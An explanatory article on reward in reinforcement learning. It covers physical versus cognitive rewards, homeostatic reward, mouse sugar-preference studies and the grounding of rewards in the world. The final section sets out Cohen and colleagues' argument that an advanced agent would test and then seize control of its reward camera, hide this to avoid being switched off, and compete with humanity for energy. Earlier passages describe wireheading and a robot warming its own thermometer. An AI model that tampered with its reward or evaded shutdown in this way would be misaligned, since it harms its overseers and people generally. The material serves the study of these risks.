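# Physical and Cognitive Rewards for Artificial Agents, and How Reward Is Tied to the World

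## What a reward is and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns how to act from rewards, a stream of numbers that measure how well things are going. An agent here is anything that takes in information and selects actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. A program learning chess might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time, while a robot learning to walk might receive a number proportional to its forward speed. The agent tries actions and comes to favour those that tend to be followed by higher reward, without being told which ones to take.

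Physical rewards come from a signal produced outside the agent's thinking, such as a sensor reading, the press of a button, or the result of a test. Cognitive rewards come from the agent's own cognitive states. They may track the condition of the agent's knowledge, such as how well it predicts (epistemic rewards), or what its internal picture of the world represents as true (belief-based rewards). They may also come from an outside instrument that reads the agent's internal activity (activation-based rewards). "Physical reward" and "cognitive reward" are not established terms, and researchers who work on particular cases have their own names for them. Both kinds raise the problem of grounding, which is the dependence of a reward, or of a goal that an agent has learned, on the state of the world it is supposed to be about.

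### Action, observation, reward

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) argue that an intelligent agent needs a goal and some way of receiving it. A designer could build the goal in, but then the agent could only ever have that one. Explaining the goal in words would require a command of language that even a dog or a cat lacks. They therefore add a channel for the simplest signal they can find, a number for how good the agent's current situation is. Every such agent has the same goal in the narrow sense of collecting as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense its goal can be almost anything, because the environment may attach reward to winning a game or solving a puzzle. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers use "goal" in both senses, for maximising reward over time and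 for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon.

Suppose a robot must keep the air in a greenhouse between 18 and 22 °C. It can open a vent, run a heater or wait. At each step *t* it receives an observation oₜ, such as a thermometer reading and a camera image, and a reward rₜ, then takes an action aₜ. In a toy example from Legg and Hutter that fits this case, the possible observations are cold, warm, hot and roasting, with rewards of 0.0, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.0. The record o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… is the history, and hₜ is the history up to the robot's choice at step *t*. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability π(a | h) to each action *a* given the history *h*.

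The reward signal is the number rₜ. The reward function is the rule or mechanism that turns some input into that number, for example "1 if the thermometer reads between 18 and 22, otherwise 0". Two quite different reward functions can produce the same signal for months, and an agent that sees only the signal cannot tell which one it has.

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous about time. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with an environment in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives its own pick as the reward. One agent tosses a fair coin every time. Another picks 0 for the first 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, then tosses a coin as well. The coin-tosser does better over the first hundred cycles and worse over the next 4,900, and in the long run the two are level. The usual remedy is to weight later rewards less. The return from step *t* is then

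Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If the reward is 1 at every step the return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so a γ close to 1 makes for a far-sighted agent. A value function gives the return to expect from a given point onwards under a given policy: Vπ(h) = E[Gₜ | hₜ = h]. Reward and value can come apart sharply. If the greenhouse is at 21 °C on a winter evening and the vent is wide open, the next few rewards will be perfect, but the value of the situation is poor, because the cold is on its way in.

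### What the robot cannot see

The robot never has the air temperature itself. It has readings, and readings can be wrong. To get from readings to the air it needs a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings with which it predicts what its actions will do. Write x for the true state of the greenhouse, which stays hidden. The model supplies two kinds of probability: p(x′ | x, a), for how the state changes after an action, and p(o | x), for what the instruments will show in a given state. From these the robot can maintain a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state given everything that has reached it so far: bₜ(x) = Pr(xₜ = x | hₜ). After each action and observation, Bayes' rule revises it:

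bₜ₊₁(x′) ∝ p(oₜ₊₁ | x′) · Σₓ p(x′ | x, aₜ) bₜ(x)

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose there are only two hidden states, air in range and air out of range, and the robot believes with probability 0.8 that the air is in range. It leaves the vent open. According to its model, air that is in range stays there with probability 0.8, and air that is out of range comes back with probability 0.3. Before the robot reads the thermometer, its belief that the air is in range should therefore fall to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Suppose that, in the model, the thermometer gives an in-range reading 90 per cent of the time when the air is in range and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. An in-range reading then raises the belief to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or about 0.91, and an out-of-range reading lowers it to about 0.23.

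Every quantity in that calculation is either an input the robot received or part of its model. The air affects the calculation only through the thermometer and whatever the model gets right about how thermometers behave.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected total of a single received number, called the reward. Reward in this sense is not the same as pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher of mind Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who is working towards a reward even though the training hurts. Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward and pleasure are related.

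Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, therefore ask what a goal would have to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, and lay down five conditions. The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

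- Completeness: the preferences rank any two gambles, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between apple and chocolate to the same toss between banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: for any middling outcome there is some gamble between a better and a worse one that is exactly as good.

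Preferences that meet these four conditions behave as if a utility *u* attached to each history and the agent maximised its expected value. One could stop there and define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises *u*. The trouble is that such a reward may depend on the entire past, which neither a limited agent nor a limited observer can keep in memory. Bowling and colleagues want a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, and this takes their fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step *z* in front of two different histories, and the gap in desirability between them may only scale by a factor γ(z) between 0 and 1. With all five conditions in place,

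u(z·h) = r(z) + γ(z) u(h)

where z·h is the history *h* with *z* put in front of it. That is the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Their theorem runs in both directions, so a goal that breaks any of the conditions has no reward of this form.

Such goals are easy to find. Suppose the greenhouse holds a crop that needs one cold night but is spoiled by a second. The first cold night should earn a positive reward and the second a negative one, but the two nights can look identical to the robot, so no reward based on "cold night" alone will work. The designer can add a count of cold nights to the observation, which is a common kind of fix.

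Other objections concern the use of a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, arguing that a reward function cannot represent goods that are incomparable or share no common measure. Silver and colleagues made a related claim in 2021, that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to them and disputes that methods for several objectives are the special case.

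The greenhouse goal, "Keep the air between 18 and 22 °C", easily satisfies the five conditions. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists for a goal that meets these conditions, but a designer also needs an input for that function. They allow two arrangements. In the first, the reward is part of the agent's observation or something the agent can compute from it, and they call the goals subjective. In the second, an external observer supplies the reward as an extra signal, and the goals are objective in the sense that they belong to a designer with experiences of their own. A grower who measures the air with a good thermometer and types in a score is an example of the second.

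### Why the reward sits outside the agent

By convention, the reward comes from the environment, even when the hardware that calculates it is inside the robot. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of the environment, including the robot's motors, its sensors and the chip that calculates the reward. What the agent knows does not affect this boundary. A robot may know its reward function completely and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

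Legg and Hutter explain why reward is conventionally treated as part of the environment. Strictly speaking, they write, reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and a universe has no notion of reward for any particular agent. Humans have a built-in interpreter, which makes touching something hot painful. Legg and Hutter still keep reward outside the agent, because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They add that people can't easily do this, except with drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. They think the most accurate picture has three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treat the goal system as part of the environment, as most of the field does.

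The convention is a stipulation, and it may not hold for a real machine. A robot with an arm can reach its own thermometer and change the reading, and driving the reward signal up directly in some such way is called wireheading. Cognitive rewards raise a different problem for the convention. The rule "reward the robot according to its belief that the air is in range" can be in code the robot cannot edit, but the rule's input is the robot's belief, which the robot constantly changes by learning and by choosing where to look.

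### Reward in training and reward in planning

Reward can act on an agent in two ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. In training, reward alters the agent. A typical learning rule nudges the estimated value of a situation towards what actually followed:

V(h) ← V(h) + α[r + γV(h′) − V(h)]

Here h′ is the history one step later and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the robot opens the vent and things turn out worse than estimated, the estimate falls, and the policy shifts away from opening the vent in such conditions. The robot doesn't need to represent reward or know that it exists. The reward acts on it from outside, much as selection acts on a breed of dog. Once training stops, the reward can disappear, and the robot will still act on the dispositions that training gave it.

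In planning, by contrast, the agent itself uses the reward. It runs its world model forward to predict the rewards of different courses of action, then takes the one with the highest predicted return. It can choose an action it has never tried, provided its model predicts that the action will bring a high return. This makes planning powerful, but it also makes the exact content of the reward function matter more. Suppose the reward depends on the thermometer. A robot that learns only by trial and error will learn to warm the thermometer by hand if it happens to try it, while a planner with a good enough model could work this out in advance. Many systems combine the two approaches, learning a model from experience and then planning with it, or training a policy on the model's simulated experience.

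### Four rewards for one greenhouse

The grower would like to base the reward on the actual temperature of the air. This is the intended reward, the one a designer would give if they could observe the true state of the world directly. The grower cannot use it, because every measurement of the air depends on an instrument. The other rewards in the table could be built. The entries for the cold, sunny morning assume that the air is at 16 °C and that direct sun on the thermometer has raised its reading to 20 °C. The robot's belief comes from the worked example above, where its model does not account for sunlight on the thermometer.

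| Reward | What sets the number | Cold, sunny morning | Steady afternoon, air at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 if the true air temperature is between 18 and 22 °C, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Physical | 1 if the thermometer reads between 18 and 22 °C, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Belief-based | The robot's own probability that the air is in range | About 0.91 | Close to 1 |
| Epistemic | How much the robot's predictions about the greenhouse have just improved | Positive, if the robot works out what the sun is doing | Close to 0 |

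On the steady afternoon, the physical and belief-based rewards agree with the intended one, so a grower who checked only on such afternoons would think either of them sound. The epistemic reward is near zero because there is nothing left to learn, which gives a robot working for it some reason to let the temperature drift. On the cold morning, the thermometer reward is wrong. The belief-based reward is wrong too, but a better world model could fix that. If the robot had learned how sunlight affects thermometers, the same reading would have changed its belief much less. It is less clear whether a robot rewarded for its beliefs would have any reason to learn the better model, since the worse one gives it more reward.

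So the grower has to choose whether to reward the robot for the reading, for what it believes or for what it learns. None of these is a reward for the air itself. Which of them, if any, would keep the robot concerned with the air?

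## How physical and cognitive rewards differ

Physical and cognitive rewards differ in the variable that the reward function takes as input. Every reward is physical in the sense that a number that affects learning has to exist in some material. The greenhouse robot's belief that the air is in range, for example, exists as a pattern of electric charge in a memory chip, which makes it as physical as the column of liquid in a thermometer.

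A physical reward is a function of an outside signal, rₜ = f(sₜ), and a cognitive reward is a function of a cognitive state, rₜ = f(cₜ), where *t* is the time step. The two inputs usually change together, because the robot forms its beliefs from thermometer readings and its beliefs guide the actions that change the next readings. A record of past rewards therefore seldom shows which kind they were. One way to tell them apart is to imagine holding every outside signal fixed, changing only what the agent thinks, and checking whether the reward changes. If someone edited the robot's belief from 0.91 to 0.5 while the thermometer stayed at 20 °C, the thermometer reward would still be 1, but the belief-based reward would drop to 0.5. Some reward functions take both inputs, and their rewards are mixed.

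### Epistemic, belief-based and activation-based rewards

An epistemic reward depends on the condition of the agent's knowledge, whatever that knowledge is about. One version rewards a fall in uncertainty. If the robot believes with probability *b* that the air is in range, its uncertainty in bits is the Shannon entropy

H(b) = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

which is 1 when *b* is 0.5 and 0 when the robot is certain. In the earlier worked example the robot's belief stood at 0.70 before it read the thermometer, an uncertainty of 0.88 bits. An in-range reading raised the belief to 0.91 and cut the uncertainty to 0.43 bits. An out-of-range reading lowered the belief to 0.23 and cut the uncertainty to 0.77 bits. The epistemic reward is positive either way, because the robot learned something either way.

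The belief-based reward is *b* itself, so an out-of-range reading lowers it from 0.70 to 0.23, however informative that reading is.

For an activation-based reward, the designer needs an instrument to read the robot's internal activity. If the robot's world model is a neural network, its activity at any moment is a long list of numbers *z*. The designer could fit a simple detector, such as a weighted sum w·z, to pick out the pattern that appears when the robot believes the air is in range. The reward is cognitive even though the detector isn't part of the robot, because the detector measures the robot's thinking. An activation-based reward need not correspond to any belief, since a designer could reward a pattern of activity whose meaning nobody has worked out.

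### Intrinsic, bodily and learned rewards

The division between physical and cognitive rewards differs from the established one between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the latter with two students, one who does mathematics homework because it is interesting and one who does it for the grade. They also give a stricter criterion from Oudeyer and Kaplan: an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what the information means. Curiosity is the standard example, and epistemic rewards generally meet the criterion. The robot's belief-based reward is cognitive but not intrinsic, because it depends entirely on the belief being about temperature.

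The older division between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is also blurry. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, take an evolutionary view and find that the two kinds of reward signal lie on a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them. Eating helps an animal survive more or less directly, while curiosity helps through the skills the animal learns. Many designers combine both kinds in a weighted sum, r = αr_int + βr_ext.

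Physical rewards can arise entirely inside the body, so the body's boundary does not separate them from cognitive rewards. Aubret and colleagues point out that hunger is internal but still extrinsic, because the signal reaches the cognitive system from elsewhere in the animal. A reward that depends on such a signal is physical. In *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ott (2019) contrasts bodily rewards such as the taste of food with the joy of a football goal, which nothing in human anatomy would lead us to expect. The football reward seems to be belief-based, since a supporter who has missed the offside flag celebrates just as hard as one whose team has really scored.

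The last related distinction is between reward functions that people program and those that a machine learns from examples. A programmed reward can be physical or cognitive. *The reward problem* (2024) describes how AlphaGo's developers trained their program with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game of Go. That reward is physical even when the board exists only in software, because the position on the board is not part of the player's thinking. A rule that rewards the robot with its own probability that the air is in range is equally explicit, but its reward is cognitive.

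### Inside the agent or outside it

In their standard textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto defend the convention that reward comes from the environment. They reason that reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has argued that putting reward in the environment is a mistake, and *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a 2025 blog post, makes the same argument. The post also rejects a popular fix, adding an intrinsic reward for surprise or prediction error, arguing that such rewards do not explain human curiosity.

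Ott argues for moving reward inside the agent. The world supplies stimuli, and an animal's nervous system determines how good or bad they are. This evaluation can change as the animal learns, so the same stimulus may release more dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, at one time than at another. An agent trained on a fixed external reward cannot revise its evaluations in this way, and Ott suspects that this limits its ability to form causal models. On this view, designers should provide the stimuli and let the agent interpret them.

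This is a fair description of animals, but designing artificial agents this way removes the protection that Sutton and Barto wanted. An agent that is free to assign any value to any stimulus can assign the highest value to whatever is easiest to get. Legg and Hutter feared that this would make the framework meaningless.

Singh and colleagues (2010) place reward inside the organism but still prevent the learning process from choosing it. They divide the environment into an external part and an internal part. The internal environment and the learning process together make up the organism, and all reward comes from the internal environment. A piece of fruit, for example, belongs to the external environment. The internal environment includes the animal's senses, its bodily condition, and a component called the critic, which turns what has happened into a number that the learning process receives.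 Aubret and colleagues explain the scheme by distinguishing rewards, which are events in the world, from reward signals, which are stimuli internal to the agent.

On this view, Goldberg is right about organisms, and Sutton and Barto are right about the part that learns. Sutton and Barto warn against identifying their "agent" with a whole animal or robot, so much of the disagreement is about what the word "agent" refers to. But the division doesn't determine whether a reward is physical or cognitive. One critic might take blood sugar as its input, while another compares each new observation with what the organism predicted. Both are in the internal environment, but only the second produces a cognitive reward.

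### Hard cases

Asking what the reward takes as input settles most cases that look doubtful. For example, a sensor might measure an agent's blood sugar and reward the agent for keeping it in a healthy range. The sensor is inside the body, and worry can raise blood sugar, so the agent's thoughts can affect the reward, but only by changing the blood sugar. The reward is physical because it would not change if the worry came and went while blood sugar stayed fixed.

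When a human presses an approval button, the press is an outside event like any other to the agent, even though it depends on what a person thinks, because that person is not the agent.

A learned reward model is a network that developers train to predict the scores people would give. It too is a separate system from the agent. The reward is physical if the model's input is the agent's finished text or photographs of the greenhouse, and activation-based if its input is the activity inside the agent's network. A unit test, which runs a piece of code and checks the output against the expected one, also gives a physical reward. Although every step takes place inside a computer, the reward is physical because the agent's opinion of its code has no effect on whether the code passes.

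A model that grades its own answer receives a cognitive reward, because the input is its own judgement. If developers freeze a copy of the model and have the copy do the grading, the reward is no longer cognitive, because the copy is a learned reward model like any other. Further training changes the agent but not the copy, and the agent can influence the grade only through the answers it writes.

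| Source of the reward | Input to the reward function | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-sugar sensor | Sugar in the blood | Physical | Using the agent's forecast of its blood sugar instead |
| Human's approval button | The press | Physical | Replacing the person's press with the agent's guess about it |
| Learned reward model | The agent's output | Physical | Letting the model read the agent's internal activity |
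| Unit test | The result of running the code | Physical | Asking the agent whether the code would pass |
| Model grading its own answer | The model's own judgement | Cognitive | Giving the grading to a frozen copy |

A reward for written reasoning is most accurately classified as mixed. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader that scores this reasoning is scoring text that is both an output and part of how the model thinks. Changing the thought changes the text, and changing the text changes the thought, so an imagined intervention cannot change one without the other.

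### Reward as the repair of a bodily need

Animals receive physical rewards that no designer specified. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive them from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and glucose within narrow bounds. They represent the state of the body as a point H = (h₁, …, h_N), with one coordinate for each regulated quantity, and the ideal state, or set point, as H\*. The animal's drive is its distance from the set point:

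D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

An outcome such as a drink shifts the body by some amount K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The numbers *n* and *m* are free parameters, and realistic behaviour requires n > m > 1. If *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and water is the only need, the drive is the square of the shortfall. An animal 4 units short of water then has a drive of 16, and drinking one unit lowers it to 9, for a reward of 7. The same drink gives a reward of 3 if the animal is only 2 units short, and −1 if it is at the set point. If the animal also needs food and is 4 units short of both, the reward for the drink is only about 4.3, which fits the observation that one strong need weakens the appeal of things that serve another. The formula also predicts caution. For an animal short of only water, by 4 units, a certain drink of 2 units gives a reward of 12,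 while a 50% chance of 4 units gives 8 on average.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises discounted reward of this kind also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. In discrete steps the argument takes one line. Write Dₜ for the drive at step *t* and add up the rewards:

Σₜ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the left-hand side can increase only if the later drives fall. The proof requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one, so a route that nearly kills the animal gives the same total reward as a safe route to the same place. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount the future at all.

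Later researchers applied the theory to dopamine responses in animals short of salt and built it into artificial agents with simulated bodies, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

Few rewards could be better grounded than this one, since it depends on the condition that keeps the animal alive. Unfortunately an animal has to learn from a drink before the drink has reached its blood. Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, without waiting for digestion. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain replaces K with an estimate, K̂, which it gets from the taste, smell and feel of what is in the mouth:

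r(H, K̂) = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body's internal state still changes by the true amount K, so the proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only if K̂ is right on average. It is not right on average for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Whether the reward is physical or mixed depends on where K̂ comes from. The reward remains physical if evolution fixed the link between a taste and its K̂. If the animal learned that link, one of the inputs is a prediction, and the reward is mixed. Keramati and Gutkin allow for both origins.

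They support the estimate with an older experiment on thirsty animals, which first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount straight to the stomach for the other. The first group took to pecking the yellow key and pecked less as their thirst faded. The second group never took to it. Yet water in the stomach did quench thirst. When the experimenters divided the supply between the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

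### Mice that cannot taste sugar

Mice can learn to prefer sugar water to plain water without tasting sweetness, which suggests that taste is not their only way to estimate a food's value. de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, tested mice without the *trpm5* gene, which sweet taste normally requires. The mice developed a robust preference for sucrose, and drinking it released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to tasty food. In a control test with sucralose, a sweetener without calories, normal mice drank more of it than of water, but the altered mice did not, according to Scientific American.

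The altered mice may still taste some sweetness. Eddy, Eschle and colleagues (2011) note in *A Conditioned Aversion Study of Sucrose and SC45647 Taste* that results for this strain are mixed, with some laboratories finding only a partial loss of sweet taste. Experiments that act directly on the gut or its connections to the brain do not depend on how complete that loss is.

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave mice a bottle of glucose and a bottle of the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that the mice initially found about equally attractive. Within 48 hours the mice were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle, and mice without working sweet receptors made the same switch. Glucose placed directly in the gut activated a group of neurons in the brainstem, but the sweetener did not. When the researchers silenced those neurons,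 the mice still chose either sweet drink over water but never came to prefer sugar to sweetener.

In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022), Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues looked for where the gut first distinguishes sugar from sweetener. They studied neuropod cells, which line the upper intestine and form synapses with the vagus nerve, a main route from the gut to the brain. These cells release glutamate in response to sugar and a different transmitter in response to sweetener. The team threaded a flexible optical fibre into the intestines of mice that already preferred sucrose to sucralose, and used light to switch the cells off. Sucrose then made up 58.9 per cent of what the mice drank, compared with 90.8 per cent in control animals under the same light. Blocking glutamate signals in the gut cut the preference from 82.4 to 44.0 per cent. The groups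 were small, between four and eight mice, but the preference returned in the same animals once the treatment stopped, which is hard to explain by chance differences between groups.

The signal's route to the brain is less certain than its existence. The review *Learning of food preferences* reports several earlier experiments in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut branches of the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. More recently, Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) found that glucose in the intestine triggers a rapid response in the frontal cortex through the vagus and dopamine (*Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*). Both findings could be true if the gut has more than one pathway to the brain.

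### How the late signal corrects the early one

The formula with K̂ shows why an animal needs a second signal to revise that estimate. If the animal with a shortfall of 4 needs sugar, and sugar and sweetener taste alike, then K̂ is one unit for both. Four drinks of sugar bring rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1, a total of 16, because each drink reduces the need. Four drinks of sweetener bring 7 each, a total of 28, because the need never shrinks. Without a signal to revise K̂, the animal would get more reward by drinking sweetener and staying hungry. Hunger cannot correct the mistake, since a hungrier animal values the expected sugar more.

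A signal from the gut can correct it by revising the estimate attached to each bottle:

K̂ ← K̂ + α(K_gut − K̂)

Here K_gut is the amount of sugar that the gut sensors register. If α is 0.1 and the sensors register nothing, ten drinks lower the sweetener's K̂ from 1 to about 0.35, and its reward to a hungry animal falls from 7 to about 2.7. The estimate for the sugar bottle does not change. The correction has to attach to a cue other than sweetness, such as position or flavour, that lets the mouse tell the bottles apart. The title of Peter Dayan's 2022 paper on "liking", which de Araujo (2023) cites in a set of slides, fits this account because it describes liking as an "early and editable draft" of long-run value.

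The brain might instead leave the taste reward unchanged and add a separate reward when the gut signal arrives. Results from the silenced mice somewhat support this version, since sweetness still attracted them after the gut signal had lost its effect. On either account, the late signal changes what the animal chooses next time, and Tan and colleagues showed that it can reverse a clear taste preference. They offered mice a cherry drink and a less sweet grape drink, or the same pair with the sweetness reversed. The mice chose the less sweet drink about 18 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a drug to that drink to activate the sugar-responsive brainstem neurons, which they had engineered to respond to it. After drinking this mixture for 48 hours, the mice chose the less sweet drink 61 per cent of the time. In mice without the engineered receptor, the share went from 19 to 21 per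 cent.

No sugar had reached the gut in that experiment, so the late signal can mislead an animal as well. The gut's sensor responds to molecules that a particular glucose transporter carries, whether or not the animal can use them for energy. De Araujo and colleagues had attributed their mice's preference to calories. Tan and colleagues offered mice a modified glucose that the body cannot use for energy, and the mice came to prefer it to sweetener, just as they preferred ordinary glucose. Fructose and mannose provide energy, but they did not activate the glucose-responsive vagal neurons or create a preference. A comparable pathway exists for fat, and calories do not trigger it either. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice that at first preferred sweetener switched to a fat emulsion within 48 hours, and they made a similar switch from sugar to fat when the two had the same number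 of calories.

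## Why a reward signal does not say what it stands for

In the mice, glucose and the energy it provides normally arrive together, so the gut signal alone does not show which of the two it stands for. Tan and colleagues needed a modified glucose to separate them. An artificial agent's reward is ambiguous in the same way, and a capable agent might run its own experiment to find out what the reward stands for.

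### From the air to the number

The greenhouse reward comes at the end of a causal chain. The air warms the thermometer, the thermometer sets a voltage, a chip turns the voltage into a 1 or a 0, and the robot learns from that number or plans to get more of it. The reward is well grounded if it changes when the air temperature moves in or out of range and does not change for any other reason. It failed the second condition when the morning sun warmed the thermometer while the air stayed cold.

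Every link in the chain can lose information about the air, and no later link can restore it. The thermometer reads in range 90 per cent of the time when the air is good and 20 per cent of the time when it is bad. If a faulty wire flips one reading in twenty, those rates become 86 and 23 per cent by the time the signal reaches the chip, so the signal separates good air from bad less sharply. Random errors like these average out over many readings, but the sun's effect does not, because it pushes the reading the same way every clear morning.

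The robot's world model also needs a connection to the air. Holtman (2021) explains in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that a mathematical model becomes a model of a particular world only when someone specifies how some of its variables relate to observable things in that world. Naming a variable "air temperature" does not make this connection, because the calculation would run identically under any other name.

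### What an inner state represents

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more definitions. He proposed tying the most basic symbols to the ability to sort sensory input into categories, and building the other symbols out of those.

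By that standard, a robot with a thermometer is better off than a program that has only the word "warm". But the sensor does not determine what the robot's inner state represents. The state could represent the air, the distant (distal) object, or the thermometer reading, the nearby (proximal) stimulus. Philosophers of mind call this the problem of distal content.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed a standard example involving marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets line up with the Earth's field and steer the bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held above the water can steer them up to the surface, where they die. In that case, the internal magnet is wrong if it represents the direction of oxygen-free water, but working perfectly if it represents the direction of the local magnetic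 field. The bacteria's past behaviour fits both interpretations, because the two directions coincide in their normal habitat.

Ruth Millikan answers by looking at whatever uses the inner state. Natural selection favoured the bacterium's steering system because it led to water without oxygen, and the system does its job only if such water lies where the magnet points. On her view, the magnet therefore represents that water. Dretske instead considered creatures that can detect the same object in several ways. If the sight, smell or sound of a predator can each put an animal into the same inner state, the state does not represent any single one of those stimuli. It does not represent a fixed list of them either if the animal keeps learning new cues. The cues have only the predator in common, so on his view the state represents the predator.

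Millikan's answer gives the greenhouse reward a clear meaning, because the grower installed it for the sake of the air. But that history need not influence the robot, which could know why the grower installed the thermometer and still, when it plans, choose whatever action produces the best readings.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with how its reward is provided. Their thought experiment assumes that the designers have solved the problem of what to reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always a correct measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

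After a while the agent has a record of rewards to explain. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. Another is that it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit every reward so far, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. In the interview Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, after the philosophers' problem, and sets out the argument in six assumptions:

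1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth paying for.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
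6. It can beat weaker opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The test needs only a sheet of paper with a number on it, placed between the box and the camera. The agent then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the box hypothesis. The agent is right to reject that hypothesis, because its reward does come from the camera. The box hypothesis was correct only about what the designers wanted. No opposite test could refute the camera hypothesis, since the camera's reading causes the reward.

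A made-up calculation shows when the test is worth running. Suppose the agent earns 0.7 per step by improving the world and could earn 1 per step by controlling what the camera sees, if the camera hypothesis is true. The test costs one step's reward, and for simplicity taking control costs nothing. If *q* is the agent's probability for the camera hypothesis and *N* is the number of steps left, testing pays when

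0.3 × q × N > 0.7

If *q* is 1 per cent, the test is worthwhile only when more than 233 steps remain. If only five steps remain, *q* must exceed 47 per cent for the test to be worthwhile.

Once the agent learns that the camera determines its reward, it does best by keeping a 1 in front of the lens. People who noticed would switch the agent off, so Cohen expects a long-term planner to secure its position before doing anything visible. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats to the camera. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would never finish protecting the camera and would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

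### How well the assumptions hold

The first assumption fails for many existing systems, which can do a narrow task well without any hypothesis about where reward comes from. Cohen argues that a versatile agent does need one. He imagines an agent that plays each of a long series of unfamiliar video games fifty times. To do well, it must work out early in each game what earns points, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as information about its goal. Whether training produces agents that want reward is a separate question, and the argument covers only agents that plan in this way.

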